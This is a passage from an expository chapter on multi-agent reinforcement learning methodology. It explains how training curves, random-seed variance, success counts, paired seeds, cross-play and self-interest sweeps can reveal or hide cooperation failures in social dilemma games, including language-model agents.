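In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) looked for the same problem in language models. They used a multi-agent version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that compares each game's return with the returns of other games in its group. They grouped games that shared a random seed, so that luck in the environment cancels out. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, had 4 to 8 billion parameters, and played ten-round games against copies of themselves.

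One game was the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with the actions renamed A and B so that the models could not simply recall it. In the other two, the players divided items that they valued differently. In one of these, Trust-and-Split, each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other player. The players exchange messages, and then each states how many of ten coins it wants. If the demands total more than ten, the coins are divided in proportion to the demands.

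Both reference lines follow from the rules. If all ten coins go to the player who values them at 10, the pair earns 100, or 50 each on average over many rounds. If both players demand everything, each gets five coins and the pair earns 50 + 5 = 55, or 27.5 each on average. In a single round, demanding more never reduces a player's own share, whatever its partner demands, so demanding everything is a best reply.

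The trained agents averaged 27.5 per round with individual rewards and 49.9 with summed rewards, which are twice the team reward. The agents with individual rewards usually told the truth about their hands but then demanded all the coins.

All the model families ended at the greedy payoff in all three games, but their curves differed. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model started above the payoff of mutual defection and drifted down. In the two dividing games, the Qwen models briefly rose above the greedy level before falling back, while the Llama and Gemma models began below it and climbed straight to it. Without the reference lines, the Llama and Gemma curves in these two games would look like ordinary successful learning, with a steady rise and then a plateau.

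Even a payoff that matches the prediction can come from different behaviours. If both players in Trust-and-Split asked for five coins, each would get five and they would again average 27.5, so an even split and all-out greed give the same curve. Piche and colleagues could tell which had happened because they read the agents' proposals.

The collective return also hides exploitation. When agents trained on summed rewards played with agents trained on individual ones, the cooperators earned 17.5 and the defectors 50.6. The average of about 34 was higher than under mutual defection, even though the cooperators earned much less than they would have if both sides had defected.

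A drift into defection is sometimes temporary. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), agents playing the prisoner's dilemma could choose their partners. Mutual defection rose at first, then gave way to exploitation after about 2,500 episodes. Most interactions ended in mutual cooperation only after 15,000 episodes, so a curve cut off at 2,500 would have been misleading.

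### A plateau below a reference line

A curve can also level off too low. When Willis and colleagues added agents to Clean Up, the return rose steadily, but it rose further once the agents shared rewards. In a recording from the plateau before sharing, three agents cleaned the river at the start of the episode, left to eat when apples appeared, and went back only when apples had stopped growing.

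Some plateaus are slow learning. Neural-network policies usually choose among actions with a softmax function, which turns a set of parameters into probabilities. For such policies, *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives a gradient proportional to the action's probability times its advantage, meaning how much more it earns than the policy's average. Suppose there are two actions, the agent cooperates with probability p, and cooperating earns it Δ more than defecting. The advantage of cooperating is then (1 − p)Δ, so the gradient is proportional to

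p(1 − p)Δ.

The factor p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to 0.0099 at p = 0.01, which makes the gradient about 25 times smaller. A given change in the parameters also moves the probability about 25 times less at p = 0.01, so the probability, and with it the return, changes about 640 times more slowly.

In the worked game with s = 0.7, an agent whose partner always cooperates earns 0.5 more by cooperating than by defecting. The table shows the progress of an agent that starts at p = 0.01 and climbs the exact gradient with a learning rate of 0.1. We treat its updates as a smooth process.

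| Updates | Probability of cooperating | Collective return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 3.03 |
| 514 | 2% | 3.06 |
| 833 | 5% | 3.15 |
| 949 | 10% | 3.30 |
| 1,082 | 50% | 4.50 |
| 1,215 | 90% | 5.70 |

The return stays close to half the optimum for more than 800 updates, and then most of the improvement occurs within about 250. This plateau is not an equilibrium, because there is none before full cooperation. Optimisers that rescale updates by the recent size of the gradient, such as the Adam optimiser used by Piche and colleagues, should shorten the plateau, but an agent at 1% still tries cooperation only once in a hundred choices.

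With more than two actions, the wait can be longer. In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) gave a learner three actions worth 1, 0.9 and 0.1, with starting probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. Ordinary policy gradient moved towards a suboptimal action and took more than 7,000 updates to escape, even though the problem had no randomness and no other agents. At the start, the parameter of the second-best action grows over four times as fast as that of the best one, because the agent chooses the second-best action more often. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) adds that when a policy is almost certain of its action, the noise in the updates also nearly vanishes, so the agent is unlikely to escape by luck.

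Learning also slows when Δ is small, as it is just inside the range of s where cooperation yields more reward. Willis and colleagues trained some agents at a self-interest slightly above their estimate of s*, starting from policies learned alone. These agents learned to cooperate, but more slowly than agents at s*. In shorter runs, this setting could have looked like a failure.

A high plateau in a training curve may also be temporary. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss, 2025) studies pairs of agents that play the prisoner's dilemma using Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action and favours the one with the higher estimate. Under some settings, the pairs cooperated for so long that they appeared to have settled, but they later stopped cooperating. When the agents gave more weight to future rewards, their behaviour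 could also oscillate without settling.

Agents that explore too little can keep cooperating even though an agent would earn more by defecting. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calculates when this happens to Q-learners in a game where cooperating costs c and gives the partner b. If the learners start with optimistic estimates, they can settle on frequent cooperation when their exploration rate is below 1 − √(c/b), which is 0.5 for a cost of 1 and a benefit of 4. Above that threshold, they defect.

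Geng and colleagues also found that chance can end a long period of mutual defection. In a stag hunt, Q-learners that began by defecting switched to cooperation sooner when they learned from smaller batches of experience, because smaller batches make the updates noisier. The rate of switching falls exponentially as batch size grows. Two runs of the same length may therefore produce different curves only because one used larger batches, and the run with the flat curve might have switched with more training.

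### Causes that leave the same curve

Piche and colleagues modified GRPO with a term that teaches agents to reciprocate, then tested two variants in Trust-and-Split, each with one component removed. Without the comparison between games with the same seed, agents learned almost nothing and stayed near the original model, at about 27.0 per round. Without the reciprocity term, they learned to be greedy and averaged 29.0. Both figures are close to the 27.5 of fully greedy play, so the final return does not show whether agents learned to defect or hardly learned at all.

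A training curve shows what agents earn from their current behaviour, not what one of them could earn by changing only its own, so it cannot show whether they are at a Nash equilibrium. A flat curve below the optimum could result from a non-cooperative equilibrium, a local optimum, a cooperative act that exploration almost never finds, a failure of credit assignment, or slow learning. More training can reveal slow learning if the curve starts to rise, but cannot rule it out, however long the curve stays flat.

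A falling curve is also ambiguous, since it may mean that agents have learned to exploit each other or that training has broken down. When Piche and colleagues tried their modified method on another language model, Olmo 3, all three runs failed. After about 400 updates, the model's choices became much more random and its outputs stopped following the required format. Counting malformed outputs would distinguish this breakdown from learned greed, in which agents still follow the format. Averaging several runs can make such a sudden change look like a gentle decline, so it is clearest in the curves of individual runs.

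## What differences between random seeds reveal

Researchers usually train the same agents with several seeds and report the average. If a game has two stable outcomes, the average hides how many runs ended in each. Individual runs can reveal both outcomes, but five or ten runs are often too few to measure how often each occurs. Runs also differ for reasons unrelated to equilibria.

### What a seed changes

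Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, compare the sources of variation between runs to nature and nurture. Agents start with different network weights, and chance in their sampled actions and in the environment then gives them different experiences. Because agents learn from data their own behaviour produces, one lucky early episode can change all the data they learn from afterwards.

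In a game with two stable outcomes, small differences of this kind can determine which one a run reaches. In the worked game at s = 0.7, new networks usually start close to the 50% threshold, so slightly good or bad luck in the first few updates can lead a pair to mutual cooperation or mutual defection.

At s = 0.65 the threshold is only 25%, so the same luck rarely changes the outcome and almost every run cooperates, even though mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Agreement between seeds does not show that a game has only one equilibrium, because all the runs may have started well inside the same basin of attraction.

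### Two clusters of results

Suppose a share q of runs ends in cooperation and the rest in defection, with a distance D between the two returns. A cooperative run then lies (1 − q)D above the mean, and a defecting run lies qD below it. The average squared distance from the mean is q(1 − q)²D² + (1 − q)q²D², which simplifies to q(1 − q)D². The standard deviation between runs is therefore

D × √(q(1 − q)).

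With payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, D is 2.

| Share of runs that cooperate | Mean | Standard deviation | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.00 | between 1 and 3 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 0.87 | 3 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 0 | 3 |

At q = 0.25 the mean payoff is 1.5, but no run earns that amount. Adding runs only makes the estimate of this mean more precise. With 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval would be about 1.33 to 1.67.

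The spread between seeds is greatest when half the runs cooperate, so it should peak near the weighting s that splits the runs evenly. This may explain the spread between runs near the threshold in Commons Harvest.

Results vary little between seeds when every run succeeds, but also when every run is trapped. When Piche and colleagues trained eight seeds on Trust-and-Split with individual rewards, all ended at the greedy payoff, with a standard deviation of zero. With summed rewards, eight seeds came close to the best payoff, with a standard deviation of 0.1. In Zhang and Zhao's experiments, when only the resource producers learned, ten seeds had a mean collective return of 1,759 and a standard deviation of 49. All ten were well below the 2,199 that agents earned by moving at random.

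The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer possible run results from a published mean and standard deviation. In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann (2022) trained pairs of agents on matrix games while a third agent, the planner, gave them extra rewards and penalties to encourage cooperation. In a stag hunt where the planner could only transfer reward between the players, the final probability of mutual cooperation averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 45.3%. Seven runs at 98.9% and three at zero would give the same mean and standard deviation.

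A more general check doesn't require guessing the number of runs. If a quantity lies between 0 and 1 and has mean m, its standard deviation cannot exceed √(m(1 − m)), and it reaches that limit only if every run is at 0 or 1. In Baumann's stag hunt, the mean was 69.2%, which gives a limit of 46.2%, and the standard deviation was 98% of that limit. In one of Baumann's prisoner's dilemma experiments, the mean was 61.3% and the standard deviation was 20.0%, against a limit of 48.7%, so many of those runs must have ended at intermediate values.

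### How many runs are enough

Suppose all five training runs end in cooperation. The standard deviation between runs and the width of the usual confidence interval for the mean are both close to zero, which makes the result look certain. But if each run has a probability t of getting trapped, all five avoid this with probability (1 − t)⁵, which stays above 5% until t reaches about 45%. At 95% confidence, five successes are therefore consistent with any trap probability up to about 45%. Ten successes out of ten lower this limit to 26%, and thirty out of thirty lower it to just under 10%. Getting it below 5% takes 59 successes in a row.

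Rare successes are just as easy to miss as rare failures.

| Share of runs that cooperate | Chance that five runs all fail | Runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 5 |
| 0.25 | 24% | 11 |
| 0.1 | 59% | 29 |
| 0.04 | 82% | 74 |

In the experiments described earlier, ordinary policy gradient reached cooperation in 8% of runs of the iterated prisoner's dilemma. An experimenter with five seeds would have seen no cooperation about two times in three, and might have concluded that the method never leads to cooperation.

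Patterson and colleagues' 2023 guide describes the opposite mistake with a single agent. They trained DQN, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network, to cross a small map with puddles. About 5% of runs failed badly, so a set of ten runs would include no bad failures about 60% of the time. In one such set, four of the confidence-interval methods they tried gave intervals that missed the true mean. They needed about 30 runs to estimate the mean accurately.

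Comparing methods is harder still. If two methods both cooperate in half their runs and each gets five seeds, one will have at least two more cooperative runs than the other 34% of the time. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared five runs each of two single-agent learning algorithms with the same true performance, and a standard statistical test gave a p-value of 0.031, below the usual cut-off of 0.05. They also point out that such tests assume roughly bell-shaped results. Results that form two separate clusters violate this assumption.

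Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often small studies rank algorithms wrongly. They ran four algorithms 250 times at every combination of settings in six simple environments to establish the true order, then simulated small studies by sampling from those runs. With three runs per setting, the ranking was wrong between 7% and 54% of the time, depending on the environment. With 30 runs it was wrong up to 22% of the time, and with 100 runs at most 1%. Part of the error arose because each simulated study also used its few runs to choose the settings.

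An experiment in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) illustrates how serious that last problem is for methods with many settings to tune. The agents play a complicated version of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and each receives a noisy measure of how different the two policies are. Mutual cooperation can then be an equilibrium, because an agent that shifts towards defection becomes less similar to its partner and loses the partner's cooperation. One of the training methods tested was LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), in which each agent takes into account how its own update will affect its partner's next update.

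Oesterheld and colleagues tested 128 combinations of LOLA settings with five seeds each. In one run the agents learned to cooperate unusually clearly, but none of the other four seeds with the same settings produced significant cooperation. Six combinations left both agents better off than mutual defection in at least three of the five seeds. When the researchers ran each of these six with 20 more seeds, the number of successes per combination ranged from 1 to 12, for a total of 41 out of 120.

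Selecting settings that succeeded by luck would produce a drop like this one, from at least 60% to 34%. If all 128 combinations had a true success rate of 20%, about seven of them would succeed on at least three of five seeds by chance. Testing the chosen settings on new seeds removes this bias. For comparison, a method that first trained agents to cooperate with copies of themselves reached partial cooperation in 26 of 28 seeds.

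### How to report the runs

A plot should show every run, either as a thin line for its training curve or as a point for its final return. Readers can then easily see whether the runs form two clusters. Training curves also show whether a run moves from one cluster to the other late in training.

The next most useful figure is the number of runs that succeeded. The experimenter should choose the success threshold in advance and set it well above the return of trapped agents. Shcherbinin and colleagues used a pilot study in their neural-network experiments, and it produced a threshold of zero for two environments. Their summaries therefore counted practically any non-zero return there as a success, so the researchers relied on the individual returns instead.

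A success count also needs an interval. The textbook formula for a proportion gives an interval of zero width after five successes out of five, so it is useless where it matters most. The Wilson interval avoids this. For k successes in n runs, its 95% limits are

(k + 1.92)/(n + 3.84) ± 1.96/(n + 3.84) × √(k(n − k)/n + 0.96).

| Successes | Wilson 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 57% to 100% |
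| 6 of 8 | 41% to 93% |
| 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% |
| 1 of 25 | 1% to 20% |
| 4 of 25 | 6% to 35% |
| 26 of 28 | 77% to 98% |

The median shows how a typical run performs, and one extreme seed cannot distort it. This mattered when Shcherbinin and colleagues trained agents in Overcooked, a cooking game, in a kitchen where a counter separates two cooks and neither can make soup alone. They trained 25 seeds with each of five methods, and every method had a median return of zero.

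The highest mean, 4.77, came from a version of PPO that corrects each update for how the partner will learn. One of its seeds reached 117, while the other 24 averaged about 0.1. The two-cluster formula with D = 117 and q = 1/25 gives a standard deviation of 22.9, which matches the published figure, so this one seed accounts for nearly all the spread. Ordinary independent PPO had a lower mean, 3.10, but more successful seeds, with four earning between 3 and 34.5. The Wilson intervals for one and four successes out of 25 overlap, so the experiment does not settle which method succeeds more often.

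The median can also mislead when results form two clusters. It stays at the lower value as the share of cooperative runs rises from 0 to almost 50%, then jumps to the higher one. A method that raised this share from 10% to 45% would leave the median unchanged, so papers should always report the number of successful runs alongside it.

The interquartile mean is riskier because it drops the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest. With eight seeds, it discards both failures if two get trapped, and both successes if only two succeed. Patterson and colleagues warn in their 2023 guide against using it just to reduce the number of runs, because the failures it removes may be a real property of the algorithm.

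Extra test episodes cannot replace extra training runs. Running a thousand episodes with one trained group measures that group's return precisely, but not how often training produces such a group. Zhang and Zhao therefore average all the tests of each trained population before comparing populations, so that each training seed counts once. They also report counts alongside means. For example, agents formed bands that travelled round the ring in all ten seeds under some learning rates and in none under others.

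### Other reasons why seeds disagree

Scores that form two clusters across random seeds do not prove that a game has two equilibria, because training a single agent can produce the same pattern. In a 2024 study, Patterson and colleagues trained one agent to balance a pole on a cart. Of 250 runs, about 70% scored near 20 and the rest near 250. Since there was no other agent, the low scores could not have come from a conflict of interest or doubt about a partner.

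In the same study's puddle environment, smaller learning steps increased the share of runs in the better cluster without moving either cluster. This suggests a test for games. When steps are small, changing both agents' learning rates equally does not move the basins of attraction, so if the share of cooperative runs depends strongly on the learning rate, noise or instability probably helps determine which runs succeed.

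Incentives may also have had little to do with the failed seeds in Overcooked. The cooks split the reward for each soup equally, so neither gained by failing to cooperate. Without small extra rewards for steps such as picking up an onion, ordinary PPO could not learn the task at all in the available training time. In most seeds, the cooks probably never discovered the full sequence of actions.

Slow learning can produce temporary clusters. In the earlier example of a slow learner whose partner always cooperates, an agent that starts by cooperating 2% of the time is 514 updates ahead of one that starts at 1%. After 800 updates, the agent that started at 1% still cooperates less than 5% of the time, while the other cooperates more than 90% of the time. A histogram would then show two distant clusters, although both agents are following the same learning path and will soon cooperate at nearly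 the same rate.

Instability has a similar effect, except that runs may move in either direction. Of the 41 successful LOLA runs in the follow-up by Oesterheld and colleagues, 19 were unstable. In those 19, both agents did better than mutual defection in the last 50 updates, but not throughout the last 5,000 of the 30,000 updates. A single update could change the agents' rewards greatly, so stopping slightly earlier would have changed which seeds counted as successes.

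Technical faults are harder to separate from bad equilibria, as Piche and colleagues found with Advantage Alignment, the reciprocity term they added to GRPO. In Trust-and-Split, their agents learned to cooperate in six of eight seeds and ended at the greedy payoff of 27.5 in the other two. The mean payoff across all eight was 41.6, with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the six cooperative seeds must have averaged about 46. The gap between the two groups would by itself produce a standard deviation of 8.1, so it explains most of the spread.

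The lower cluster lies at the payoff of mutual greed, which suggests that the two failed seeds fell into the basin of the greedy equilibrium. But in those seeds, the probabilities that the models assigned to their outputs during play also stopped matching those used in the training step, which made the updates unreliable. The models' language drifted, and they often broke the required format. Retries for a valid answer slowed the games, so these seeds also received fewer updates in the same time. The mismatch may have caused the failures, or it may have appeared after the agents had already become greedy. Plotting malformed outputs next to the return for each seed would help establish which came first.

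Piche and colleagues also trained three seeds without the store of earlier opponents that their full method uses. In Trust-and-Split, these seeds averaged 42.1, about the same as the full method, with a much smaller standard deviation of 0.45. This low spread is weak evidence that removing the store prevents failures, because three seeds would all succeed 42% of the time even if a quarter of all seeds failed. In one of the other two games, the agents trained without the store became greedy.

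Sometimes the runs form no clear clusters. Baumann also tested the planner in the Coin Game, where two agents collect red and blue coins on a three-by-three grid. An agent gets a reward of 1 for any coin it takes, but the other agent loses 2 if the coin was its colour, so when both agents take coins of either colour, their total return averages zero. All five training runs ended with a total return above zero, some only slightly. Baumann suggests that training may be unstable or get stuck in local optima.

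The runs also differed in who benefited. In some, one agent earned much more than the other, and in one run an agent did worse than under mutual greed. A plot of the collective return alone would not show these differences. Baumann tentatively suggests that the planner had learned to reward or punish agents for taking coins of any colour, so that one agent collected more coins overall.

### Using the same seeds for two methods

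Running two methods or two values of s on the same seeds can remove much of the noise from a comparison between them. In the worked game, the threshold for cooperation is 0.4 at s = 0.68 and 0.6 at s = 0.72. If both agents start with the same probability of cooperating, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, then 60% of runs cooperate at s = 0.68 and 40% at s = 0.72.

If the two conditions use different seeds, one may draw better starting points by chance. When both use the same seeds, every starting point below 0.4 leads to defection in both conditions, and every one above 0.6 leads to cooperation in both. Only the starting points in between lead to different outcomes in the two conditions, and all of these outcomes change in the same direction.

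For n pairs of runs, the variance of the estimated difference is

(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)/n,

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations under the two conditions and ρ is the correlation between the two results for the same seed. With separate seeds, the last term disappears. If the two standard deviations are equal, pairing is worth as much as multiplying the number of runs by 1/(1 − ρ). In the example ρ is 2/3, so 20 paired seeds are as informative as 60 unpaired runs of each condition.

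Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured this correlation in a simulated economy of 100 households. A government learned its tax policy with or without the option of paying everyone a basic income. Across 22 seeds, the correlations for national income and wealth inequality ranged from 0.68 to 0.99.

When the government's goal combined income and equality, basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality that ranges from 0 to 1, by 0.039. With runs paired by seed, the 95% interval was −0.052 to −0.027. When Sharma treated the same runs as independent, the interval widened to −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. Getting an interval as narrow as the paired one with separate seeds would take about 21 times as many runs.

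Sharma suggests that basins of attraction explain the high correlations. Learning seems to end in one of a few tax regimes, and the seed largely determines which one. Adding basic income then changes the policy only within that regime. The results for average income support this explanation, because the difference between two policies trained with the same seed was typically less than 15% of the variation across seeds. For wealth inequality the figure was 50% to 70%, so the explanation fits that measure less well.

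Pairing also makes a comparison of success counts more informative, because it shows which seeds changed outcome. In the tabular stag hunt of Shcherbinin and colleagues, ordinary policy gradient reached cooperation in 27 of 100 seeds and Meta-MAPG in 42 of the same 100. The Wilson intervals overlap slightly. But when the researchers ran both methods from each of 441 starting points, Meta-MAPG turned 72 failures into successes and no successes into failures. If the 100 seeds followed the same pattern, 15 changed for the better and none for the worse. If the two methods were equally good, the probability that all 15 changes would favour Meta-MAPG would be 1 in 32,768.

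Two runs with the same seed can still have different chance events, because once agents behave differently, the program may use its random numbers in a different order. Zhang and Zhao specify what their paired runs share: where agents start in every episode, when each agent makes its decisions, and where the final test begins. The runs do not share the random draws behind individual actions.

Pairing two methods by seed doesn't reduce the variance of the estimated difference between them if the two results for a seed are uncorrelated, and it increases that variance if starts that suit one method tend to harm the other. Even when pairing helps, estimating how often a single method gets trapped takes as many seeds as before.

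### Cross-play between runs

Training runs can all succeed and still produce agents that cooperate in incompatible ways. An experimenter can check for this by having agents from different runs play together, which is called cross-play. Play between agents from the same run is called self-play.

In a 2021 working draft, *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues tested this in a repeated game called Bach or Stravinsky. If both players choose Bach, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2, and if they choose differently, both get nothing. The players can cooperate by always choosing Bach, always choosing Stravinsky, or alternating between the two, which gives them 3 and 1.5 on average.

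Stastny and colleagues trained 40 pairs of agents with LOLA. In self-play, nearly all pairs earned payoffs close to those of one of these three arrangements, and the averages were 2.69 for the first player and 1.34 for the second. In cross-play, the averages fell by about half, to 1.30 and 0.70. This is probably because the agents had learned to punish any departure from their own run's arrangement. Two agents that each cooperated well with their training partner could then treat each other as defectors.

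The cause is easier to see with a second method, which trains a cooperative policy for a chosen goal and a punishment policy for partners that deviate from it. Pairs trained to maximise the total payoff settled on Bach and earned 3.97 and 1.01, while pairs trained to avoid inequality settled on Stravinsky and earned 2 each. Both kinds of agent did almost as well with partners trained for the same goal from other seeds. When Stastny and colleagues paired agents with different goals, both players earned zero.

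This problem would be hard to detect from the collective return in self-play, since the three arrangements give similar totals of 5, 4.5 and 4 per round. The iterated prisoner's dilemma is less vulnerable because it has one obvious cooperative outcome. Clean Up may be more vulnerable, since a group can divide the cleaning in many ways. If some agents become full-time cleaners and others only eat, a new group of eaters from several successful runs would have nobody to clean the river.

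Piche and colleagues never paired learned agents from different seeds, so the 41.6 for Advantage Alignment is a self-play result. It does not show whether agents from the six cooperative seeds would have cooperated across seeds.

Cross-play needs no further training. Ten runs of a two-player game give ten self-play pairings and 90 cross-play pairings, which form a ten-by-ten grid with self-play on the diagonal. The 90 results are not independent, because they come from the same ten runs. A trapped run will usually do badly across its whole row and column, while cooperative runs with incompatible arrangements do well on the diagonal and badly with each other. This incompatibility is harmless if agents only meet the partners they trained with, but it is a serious failure if agents trained separately by different developers later have to work together.

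## Experiments that identify the cause

Repeated runs can show that training leads to different outcomes, but not why the agents stay at them. To find out, an experimenter has to change the rewards, the starting policies or some of the agents. Four such experiments help to distinguish bad incentives from failures to learn, though none is conclusive alone.

### Lowering self-interest in steps

If agents keep defecting because it earns them more reward, lowering s far enough should make them cooperate. In 2025, Willis and colleagues measured how far by training agents on their individual rewards until they were thoroughly selfish, then continuing to train them while lowering s in steps. They deliberately chose a starting point unfavourable to cooperation. If even selfish policies become cooperative at some s, mutual defection has probably stopped being stable there, and agents that start with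 other policies should cooperate too.

In the worked game, selfish agents would keep defecting until s fell below 0.6, the lower edge of the middle zone. Sweeping s downward locates this edge, which is s*.

Willis and colleagues used PPO with a separate network for each agent, so that agents could take on different roles. They ran five seeds and trained for 9,000 episodes at each value of s. With seven agents, the values of s were roughly 0.77, 0.63, 0.46, 0.33, 0.29, 0.25, 0.22, 0.18 and finally 0.14, which corresponds to the team reward. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the collective return for the stages they reported in detail.

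| Self-interest s | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 ± 231 | not reported |
| 0.33 | 295 ± 171 | 3,646 ± 416 |
| 0.29 | 540 ± 45 | 4,173 ± 374 |
| 0.25 | 510 ± 48 | 4,613 ± 439 |
| 0.22 | 524 ± 30 | 4,289 ± 674 |
| 0.18 | not reported | 4,313 ± 504 |

To choose s*, they used Dunnett's test, which compares several groups with a single control, and took the s with the highest mean as the control. Their estimate is the largest s whose mean was not significantly lower than the control's, with a p-value threshold of 0.1. In Commons Harvest, s = 0.33 was significantly worse than 0.29 (p = 0.01), so they place s* between 0.29 and 0.33. In Clean Up, s = 0.29 was worse than 0.25 (p = 0.06), so they place s* between 0.25 and 0.29. With the more usual threshold of 0.05, the Clean Up estimate would rise to between 0.29 and 0.33.

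In Commons Harvest at s = 0.46, the standard deviation was larger than the mean. Two runs near 490 and three near 20 would give that mean and standard deviation, so some groups had probably recovered while others were still stripping the patches. By s = 0.29, all five runs had recovered and the spread was small. Clean Up improved more gradually, as one would expect if agents cleaned a little more at each step. One of its seeds became unstable when s was very low.

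Willis and colleagues then checked the estimates with agents that had never been trained together on selfish rewards. They took policies that had learned alone in the environment, put them together, and trained them at one fixed s. These groups learned to cooperate at s* and with the team reward, but not at s = 1. Returns were highest at s*. The groups also learned to cooperate at a value slightly above the estimated range, though more slowly.

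In Commons Harvest, the values above the range start at s = 0.33, where the groups that started out selfish averaged only 295. The outcome near the threshold therefore seems to depend on where the agents start, as it does in the middle zone of the worked game. Willis and colleagues recommend training at s* because a selfish equilibrium may still exist just above it. Slow learning could also explain part of the difference, since long training on individual rewards may have made the selfish policies nearly deterministic.

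The sweep's five seeds are too few to rule out frequent failures, even when all five succeed. Dunnett's test assumes independent samples with equal spreads, but the same five groups pass through every stage, so the results at neighbouring values of s are not independent, and their spreads differ greatly. Using the highest mean as the control also biases the test towards finding the other values worse, because the highest of several means is usually partly due to luck.

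The benchmark is also a problem. Willis and colleagues count a group as cooperative if it does about as well as groups at the best stage of the sweep, but that stage need not be the collective optimum. In Commons Harvest it was not, because one agent alone had earned more than all seven together. The sweep shows where sharing stops helping these learners, but their reward at that point may be well below the maximum possible in the environment.

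The groups had also trained for longer by the time they reached lower values of s. By the end of the stage at 0.29, they had trained with shared rewards for 45,000 episodes, against 36,000 at the end of the stage at 0.33. Another 9,000 episodes at 0.33 might have produced some of the jump from 295 to 540. Copying each group at the end of the 0.33 stage, then training one copy at 0.33 and the other at 0.29, would separate the effect of s from that of longer training. A further copy kept at s = 1 throughout would show whether selfish agents ever recover without sharing. Switching directly from s = 1 to each value would also remove the confound, but Willis and colleagues lowered s gradually because a sudden change of reward can make agents forget what they have learned.

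Even a sweep over s with clear results can't prove that incentives were the obstacle, because sharing rewards also changes how soon they arrive and how noisy they are. If lowering s has no effect, as in the mushroom environment, the selfish policies may already have been good.

The estimates also depend on the version of the environment and the training method. In *SocialJax*, Guo and colleagues found the same best weighting for Clean Up. But by their 95% criterion, the open version of Commons Harvest needed the full team reward, whereas an s of 0.29 corresponds to a ratio of only 0.4. Versions with separate rooms needed a ratio of 0.75, and Guo and colleagues suggest that restraint is harder in an undivided orchard.

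### Lowering self-interest and raising it again

A sweep in one direction finds one edge of the middle zone. Raising s again, starting from the cooperative policies, finds the other. In the worked game, the collective return would be:

| Self-interest s | While lowering s | While raising s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |

At s = 0.7, the rewards are the same whether s is being raised or lowered, and only the agents' history differs. Physicists call this dependence on history hysteresis. A gap between the two curves suggests that both outcomes are stable under learning for the values of s that the gap spans.

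*The Shared Reward Dilemma* (Cuesta, Jiménez and colleagues, 2007) works out the theory for a different incentive, in which an outside body divides a fixed reward equally among the players who cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. If the worked game is changed so that a lone cooperator gets −2, mutual cooperation between two players is stable once the reward is at least 2, because each cooperator's half then makes up for the 1 it could gain by defecting. Mutual defection stays stable until the reward reaches 3. Cooperation therefore starts only when the reward rises to 3, but then lasts until the reward falls below 2.

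In large groups the gap can be much wider. Let ζ be the gain from exploiting a cooperator divided by the gain from defecting against a defector. If ζ is below 1/2 and few players cooperate at first, the reward must rise to 1/(4ζ(1 − ζ)) times the level that is enough to maintain full cooperation. At ζ = 0.1 this is about 2.8 times. A designer who tested only rising rewards would greatly overestimate the reward needed to keep agents cooperative.

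Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, placed 10,000 Q-learners on a square grid, each playing a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. A cooperator punished the defectors around it with a probability of 20%. Each punishment took 1 from the defector's payoff and a set amount from the cooperator's. The researchers raised that amount from 0 to 1 and then lowered it again. Over part of this range, the share of cooperators depended on whether the amount was rising or falling.

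Separate runs with identical settings supported this result. At a cost of 0.525, some populations ended in widespread cooperation and others in almost complete defection. In the runs that ended in cooperation, the number of cooperators fell at first, but small clusters of them survived and then spread. With a much weaker penalty of 0.2, cooperation declined smoothly as the cost rose, so the jump is not a general feature of these learners.

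The punishment study did not vary self-interest. *Emergence of cooperation* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to doing so, because its agents train on a mixture of their own payoff and their neighbours' average payoff. The weight on the neighbours' payoff equals the neighbours' average reputation, which rises when they cooperate and falls when they defect. Agents surrounded by cooperators therefore become less self-interested, which makes cooperation even more attractive.

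Zhao and colleagues varied the temptation b, the extra payoff from exploiting a cooperator, where mutual cooperation has a payoff of 1. From random starts, the populations could reach full cooperation for b up to 0.42. At b = 0.47, some runs ended with about 80% cooperation and others with almost none. Their approximate equations help explain this split. Cooperating gives an agent the higher mixed reward when its neighbours' reputation exceeds 4b/(1 + 5b), which is 0.56 at b = 0.47. Reputation is near 1 among steady cooperators and near 0 among steady defectors, so either pattern can persist.

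However, the 2026 forward and backward curves come from those equations. The simulations show two outcomes from random starts, but the researchers did not run the simulated learners through a sweep in both directions. The 2024 experiment is therefore better evidence for hysteresis in learning agents, although it concerns punishment costs.

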